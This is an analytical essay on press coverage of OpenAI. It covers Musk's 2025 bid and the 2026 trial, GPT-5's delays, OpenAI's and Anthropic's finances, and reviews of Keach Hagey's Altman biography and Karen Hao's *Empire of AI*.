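On 10 February 2025, the Journal broke the news that a group led by Elon Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. At the time, OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. The Star's *Elon Musk-led group makes US$97.4bil bid for control of OpenAI* (2025) credits the Journal with the story. Altman rejected the bid within hours and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion.

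The bid could complicate OpenAI's restructuring even if it failed. Under the December plan, the nonprofit would give up control of OpenAI, and the new company had to compensate it fairly. No one knew what a fair price was because control of OpenAI had never been for sale. If the company had proposed to pay $40 billion before the bid, its lawyers could have defended that figure with a valuation report, but after the bid they would have had to explain to two attorneys general why a charity should accept less than half of what someone else had offered. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, said that the bid "sets a floor", as Goldman reported in *Elon Musk’s OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty* (2025).

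A rough calculation suggests $97.4 billion was not an absurd price for control of OpenAI. Buyers usually pay a premium of 20% to 30% of a company's value for control, and occasionally up to 70%, according to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*. OpenAI was then discussing an investment at a valuation of $300 billion, so control would be worth $60 billion to $210 billion. Musk's group also promised to match any higher bid.

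The floor was not a legal minimum, because a nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its purpose and may refuse the highest price if they think the buyer would serve that purpose badly. OpenAI's board had an obvious reason to think so, since Musk's own AI company, xAI, was part of the group. The Journal reported that xAI might merge with OpenAI after a deal. Investors had recently valued xAI at $40 billion, about a quarter of OpenAI's last completed valuation of $157 billion, so a successful bid would let it catch up immediately. Even a failed bid might still make OpenAI's restructuring slower and more expensive.

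It is unclear whether Musk's bid got the charity a better price. The foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, well above his offer. But OpenAI's valuation had risen to about $500 billion by then, and the foundation had kept the control that Musk wanted to buy.

The bid hurt Musk in court. He had sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, and six months later he tried to buy the charity's assets with a group of for-profit investors. Taylor testified that this "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit" (Hairsine, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*, 2026). The jury heard less about the bid from Musk's side because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided to strike his financial aide's testimony about it, according to Swift's *Musk fixer's testimony about $97bn bid for OpenAI will be struck* (2026).

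On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The court never decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Greg Brockman had broken it, or whether they had unjustly enriched themselves. The verdict doesn't clear Altman of the conflicts that the Journal described.

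A month later a judge in San Francisco threw out a separate lawsuit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. The judge found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take the secrets, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### GPT-5, late and expensive

OpenAI needed investors' money because its models cost so much to build. Seetharaman (2024) reported on 20 December, in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, that GPT-5, known inside OpenAI as Orion, had been in development for more than 18 months. Microsoft had expected it by mid-2024. OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, each lasting months, and new problems had appeared each time, according to PYMNTS's summary of the article. Each run cost about $500 million in computing alone, according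 to Notebookcheck's summary. The model was better than GPT-4, but not by enough to justify the expense.

The report gave a shortage of data as one cause. Developers had made earlier gains largely by training bigger models on more text, and there might not be enough good text for the next step. OpenAI was trying to get around the shortage by paying people to write new material, generating data with other models, and building "reasoning" models, which spend longer working through a problem before they answer.

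Later events support the Journal's reporting on the delay. In February 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, in effect admitting that it was not good enough to be called GPT-5. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, more than a year after Microsoft had reportedly expected it. GPT-5 led the other models on a broad index of ten benchmarks, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, from DeepLearning.AI. But it scored 9.9% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, against 16% for xAI's Grok 4, and users complained about its performance and cost.

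Seetharaman had described a real problem with one way of improving models, but OpenAI was already switching to another. On the day the article appeared, the company announced o3, a reasoning model far better at mathematics and programming than its predecessors. Models have kept improving quickly since, so the more pessimistic reading of the report, that AI progress itself was running out of data, now looks wrong.

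### OpenAI's and Anthropic's finances

In November 2025 the Journal compared financial projections from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic expected to break even in 2028, while OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion that year and no profit until 2030. Much of the difference came from OpenAI's far larger planned spending on chips and data centres, which relied on demand continuing to grow and would look disastrous if it didn't.

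Figures from 2026 in OpenAI's confidential filing for a share listing show that the company had no debt but had promised to buy $665 billion worth of chips, energy and data-centre capacity. The Information obtained the figures, and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 relayed them in *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), an article with a very excitable tone. Such promises stay off the balance sheet because OpenAI mostly rents its computing power and records the cost as it uses it. OpenAI could find them very hard to escape if its revenue disappointed, though they are not the hidden debts that the article's headline implies.

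The same filing shows dealings with related parties that make OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In the first quarter of 2026, 45% of OpenAI's spending went to related parties, such as Microsoft, which is both an investor and a supplier. Related parties also provided $758 million of its revenue, 12 times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI paid for $488 million of computing with its own shares. None of this is improper in itself, but OpenAI's forecast of a profit in 2030 depends on demand, and sales to a company's own backers are weaker evidence of demand than sales to unrelated customers.

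Nobody can test either company's forecast for 2028 yet. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and now has to publish regular accounts, so investors can follow its progress towards breaking even without relying on projections obtained by newspapers.

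## The Optimist, Keach Hagey's biography of Altman

In *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey tells Altman's story from his childhood in St. Louis to his efforts to keep OpenAI ahead of its competitors. She started from the profile she and Berber Jin published in March 2023. Her publisher, Norton, says she conducted more than 200 interviews. A bookseller puts the number at more than 250, including interviews with Altman's relatives, teachers, co-founders and investors.

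Altman at first objected to the biography. He called such a book "a decade or two premature" and complained of "the warping of history" that happens when one person gets the credit for a company or a technological revolution, according to the Washington Free Beacon. He later cooperated and spent hours talking to Hagey. When she asked him why OpenAI's commercial turn seemed to have brought about the AI arms race it had wanted to avoid, he mostly equivocated, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist*.

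### Altman as a salesman

Hagey thinks Altman's great talent is persuasion. Kirkus Reviews wrote that *The Optimist* presents him as a promoter and evangelist, not a coder. Andrew Keen, who interviewed Hagey for his podcast Keen On America, suggested that she could have called the book *The Salesman*. Peter Thiel told her, "We should treat him as more of a messiah figure."

Her best example is Altman's handling of Elon Musk. When Musk tried to take over OpenAI in the late 2010s, Altman persuaded board members that Musk would be too difficult to work with. Tim Wu, reviewing the book for the New York Times, thought it showed how Altman had used Musk's fear of AI to raise enormous sums while slowly taking control of OpenAI.

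Evidence from the 2026 trial suggests that Altman's colleagues already had doubts about him in 2017. During the founders' negotiations over control that year, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Altman that they did not trust his judgements in the process, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and they also asked how it affected his political goals. Altman said in court that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. Both men stayed with him when Musk left, which supports Hagey's view of his persuasiveness, but their message shows that distrust of Altman at OpenAI began at least six years before the board fired him.

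### "Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets"

The Journal had described the less flattering side of this talent in an article published on Christmas Eve 2023. Its reporters interviewed dozens of people and found much the same story at the start-up Loopt, at Y Combinator and at OpenAI. Senior people lost confidence in Altman, influential friends helped him, and he went on to something bigger. Hagey's book covers the same three organizations. Helen Toner drew the same connection in a May 2024 interview, recounted in the commentary *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, but she had no first-hand knowledge of Loopt or Y Combinator.

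Three groups of colleagues making the same complaint would be strong evidence about Altman if they reached it independently and meant the same thing by it.

### Loopt

Altman started Loopt, a social network based on its users' locations, as a student at Stanford. The Journal reported that senior employees twice asked the board to fire him because he was working on side projects while the company was in chaos. According to Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*, The New Yorker also reported in April 2026 that senior employees had wanted him out, but over a lack of transparency. In a third account, Publishers Weekly's summary of Hagey's book, Altman nearly lost his job over allegations that he helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code in 2009.

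The employees may well have had all three complaints, but neglecting a company is different from deceiving people. The directors kept Altman both times. Mark Jacobstein, Loopt's chief operating officer, defended him to the Journal by saying that if Altman imagines something, it "sort of becomes true in his head". Jacobstein considered this an extraordinary trait in an ambitious entrepreneur, but conceded that it might lead someone to stretch the truth.

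Loopt never succeeded, and in 2012 its owners sold it "for parts", as Publishers Weekly put it. The venture capital firm Sequoia helped arrange the sale to Green Dot, another company it had backed, the Journal reported. By then Altman had been finding investments for Sequoia, including a very lucrative one in Stripe. The Journal's headline referred to this kind of help from friends.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Molo said that colleagues at Loopt had twice tried to remove Altman for "deceptive behavior", according to The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026). Asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," Bloomberg reported. His lawyers later complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. They had a point about Loopt, because a lawyer's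 question isn't evidence and the story still depends on what former employees told journalists.

### Y Combinator

Altman's departure from Y Combinator is the most disputed of the three cases. He ran the incubator for five years, until 2019. According to the Journal, Y Combinator co-founder Jessica Livingston took the lead in easing him out, and one grievance was that he had banned the partners from having outside investment funds while keeping his own. The New Yorker reported that by 2018 several partners had complained to Livingston's husband, Paul Graham, and that Graham told colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time."

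Graham denies that he and Livingston removed Altman. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) reproduces his full statement from 2024. Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years when OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with him as chief executive. Livingston then told him that if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, they should find someone else to run Y Combinator, and he agreed. Graham said they would have been just as happy if Altman had picked Y Combinator.

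In April 2026 Graham also gave his own version of the remark about lying. He remembered a partner telling him, after Altman had resigned, that some partners had been unhappy. Graham replied that Altman had assured the founders of the opposite, so Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us". Graham added that every president of Y Combinator tends to say this and that Altman's successor had been wrong about it too. If Graham's memory is accurate, he was suggesting that Altman might have lied about this one subject, which is far milder than the version in The New Yorker.

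Graham should know what he and Livingston did, but he is also Altman's old mentor. Daring Fireball noted that he never said in these replies that Altman was honest. Later that month, according to The Ringer, Graham gave Altman faint praise, writing, "I don't think he's less honest than Elon."

In May 2019 an announcement on Y Combinator's website said that Altman was "transitioning to Chairman". A few months later it said instead that he had left any formal position, and that sentence was later removed too. The Journal reported that Altman had published the announcement himself and that the partners had never agreed to it. A securities filing still listed him as chairman in 2021, though he says he didn't learn of this until much later. The edits show that something went wrong with the plan, but not whether Altman invented the chairmanship or sincerely thought he had a deal.

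The two accounts are largely compatible. Partners could have complained in 2018, and the founders could still have asked Altman to choose in 2019 because he had two jobs. The accounts still differ on whether the complaints made Graham and Livingston more eager for him to leave. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* points out that even if Graham is entirely right, Altman had taken on two incompatible jobs and gave one up only when asked.

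Sutskever's memo to OpenAI's directors adds no evidence about Y Combinator. He wrote that Altman "was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors", including setting people against each other, but he had the story from Murati, who had it from Lightcap, so the directors got it third hand. It may still have influenced them, because a director who believes a chief executive has already lost one job for misleading people will be less inclined to excuse the next discrepancy as a misunderstanding.

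### OpenAI and the case for a pattern

At OpenAI, by contrast, the people who complained have testified. Toner said the directors' concerns related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). By December 2023, the Journal had reported that Sutskever approached other directors that October and recommended firing Altman, with about 20 examples of Altman misleading executives. Sutskever's lawyer later denied that he had approached the board, but Toner's testimony that he had reached out to her supports the Journal's account.

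According to the Journal, Sutskever saw Pachocki's promotion as part of Altman's habit of promising the same responsibilities to two people. This somewhat resembles Graham's description of Altman at Y Combinator, where he told the founders what they wanted to hear. The main complaint at Loopt is less similar, at least if it was about side projects.

The complaints at Loopt are important because they came more than a decade before OpenAI's board fired Altman, from people with no stake in the later quarrel. But most of the public learned of them only after November 2023, when reporters were looking for earlier trouble. Reporters who searched the careers of other hard-driving founders as thoroughly would probably find some angry former colleagues too. Hagey has good grounds for saying that people who work closely with Altman have repeatedly stopped trusting him. It is harder to show that they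 had the same reason each time.

### Was OpenAI's structure unstable?

Hagey also thought OpenAI's mix of charity and business was unstable. The notes to her *Keen On America* interview describe it as "seemingly irresolvable". She was right that it couldn't last as it was, since OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company in October 2025, five months after the book came out. But "irresolvable" was too pessimistic. The new structure has even survived Musk's attempt to have the court undo it, though he may appeal.

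The restructuring solved OpenAI's fundraising problem by removing the limit on investors' returns. Altman testified that he could never have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit through philanthropy. The restructuring did much less to settle whether the charity can control its chief executive. Altman said in 2024 that the old board could legally fire him, but "in practice, it didn't quite work".

According to The Mendocino Voice, Molo pointed out at the trial that Altman was chief executive of both the foundation and the business it oversees, and asked whether he would be able to fire himself. "I have no present intent of doing so," Altman eventually answered. Formally, the directors would make that decision. But one of Altman's conditions for returning in 2023 had been a new board that "would work with me", so Hagey's doubts about the structure still apply to the directors who are supposed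 to supervise him.

### Does the book give Altman too much credit?

Altman's objection to being the subject of a biography is reasonable, though heeding it would also have spared him some scrutiny. Hagey argues that he merits the focus because OpenAI's success depended on his ability to win over investors and talented researchers. His own testimony supports her argument. He said that OpenAI's success at the video game Dota 2 in 2017 convinced the founders that they needed vastly more computing power. He and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors, but they needed hundreds of millions and eventually billions. Microsoft later invested $13 billion.

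OpenAI probably could not have built ChatGPT without somebody very good at raising money. But Google and Anthropic built comparable systems without Altman, so his objection is stronger for AI as a whole. It applies most to Hagey's claim that we have all "collectively stepped into a science fiction short story" of Altman's creation, which Ian Haworth singled out as premature in the Washington Free Beacon.

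### The reviews

Most reviewers admired the book. Kirkus gave it a starred review and called it "an exemplary blend of biography, financial technology reportage, and futurology". Publishers Weekly praised Hagey's "crackerjack reporting" and thought she credited Altman's brilliance in business without hiding his contradictions. According to the review digest Book Marks, James Ball of the Guardian found the book skilful and dramatic, with Altman as "the great enigma at its core". The book's publisher, Norton, quotes Richard Waters of the Financial Times as calling it "timely and myth-busting", but such a short excerpt is weak evidence of his overall opinion.

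Haworth also thought the book was impeccably detailed, but he agreed with Altman that it had come too soon. He complained of clichés about childhood computers and dropping out of Stanford, and of padding in a biography of someone who was only 40.

The harshest review came from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who often writes about AI risk. In *On Sam Altman*, Häggström (2025) called the book boring and said that Altman remained "an opaque and distant character throughout". He wasn't sure whether to blame Hagey or Altman, but suspected Hagey because her minor characters seemed just as distant. She interrupts the story about a dozen times with short biographies of these characters, and he rarely saw what they added. He thought readers who had followed AI closely would learn little about OpenAI.

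Häggström's most substantial criticism is that the book doesn't explain why Altman said much less about the danger of AI after his firing. Until then, Altman had spoken fairly openly about the possibility that AI could kill everyone, and in 2023 he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. Häggström complained that readers don't learn whether Altman had seen evidence that the danger was smaller or had decided that such talk was bad for business, which is a serious gap in a biography of the head of OpenAI.

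### Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*

Norton published *The Optimist* on 20 May 2025. Penguin Press published another book about OpenAI, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, the same day, according to Kirkus Reviews. Hao, a technology journalist, began covering the company in 2019 and at first thought its people were "the good guys". Her American subtitle, *Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI*, also names Altman, but the book covers much more than him. She had the idea in mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed, after writing a series of articles called "AI Colonialism", according to C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*.

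Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that companies like OpenAI behave like empires. They need huge quantities of scarce chips and data, and they rely on badly paid workers around the world to clean the data. Hao was one of the few journalists to get inside OpenAI early on, and she interviewed entry-level workers in several countries as well as the company's leaders and scientists, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. Hagey had access to Altman, his family and old colleagues. Her book is the better source on how he persuades people and why some of them turned against him, while Hao's has far more on how the industry harms people who never meet him.

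Altman's complaint about crediting one person with a technological revolution applies less to *Empire of AI*, because Hao's explanation would largely hold if someone else ran OpenAI. Benjamin Wallace-Wells of The New Yorker called Hagey's biography the more conventional of the two. Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer, who read both, preferred *The Optimist*. Both books' publishers quote Tim Wu as calling their book "excellent and deeply reported".
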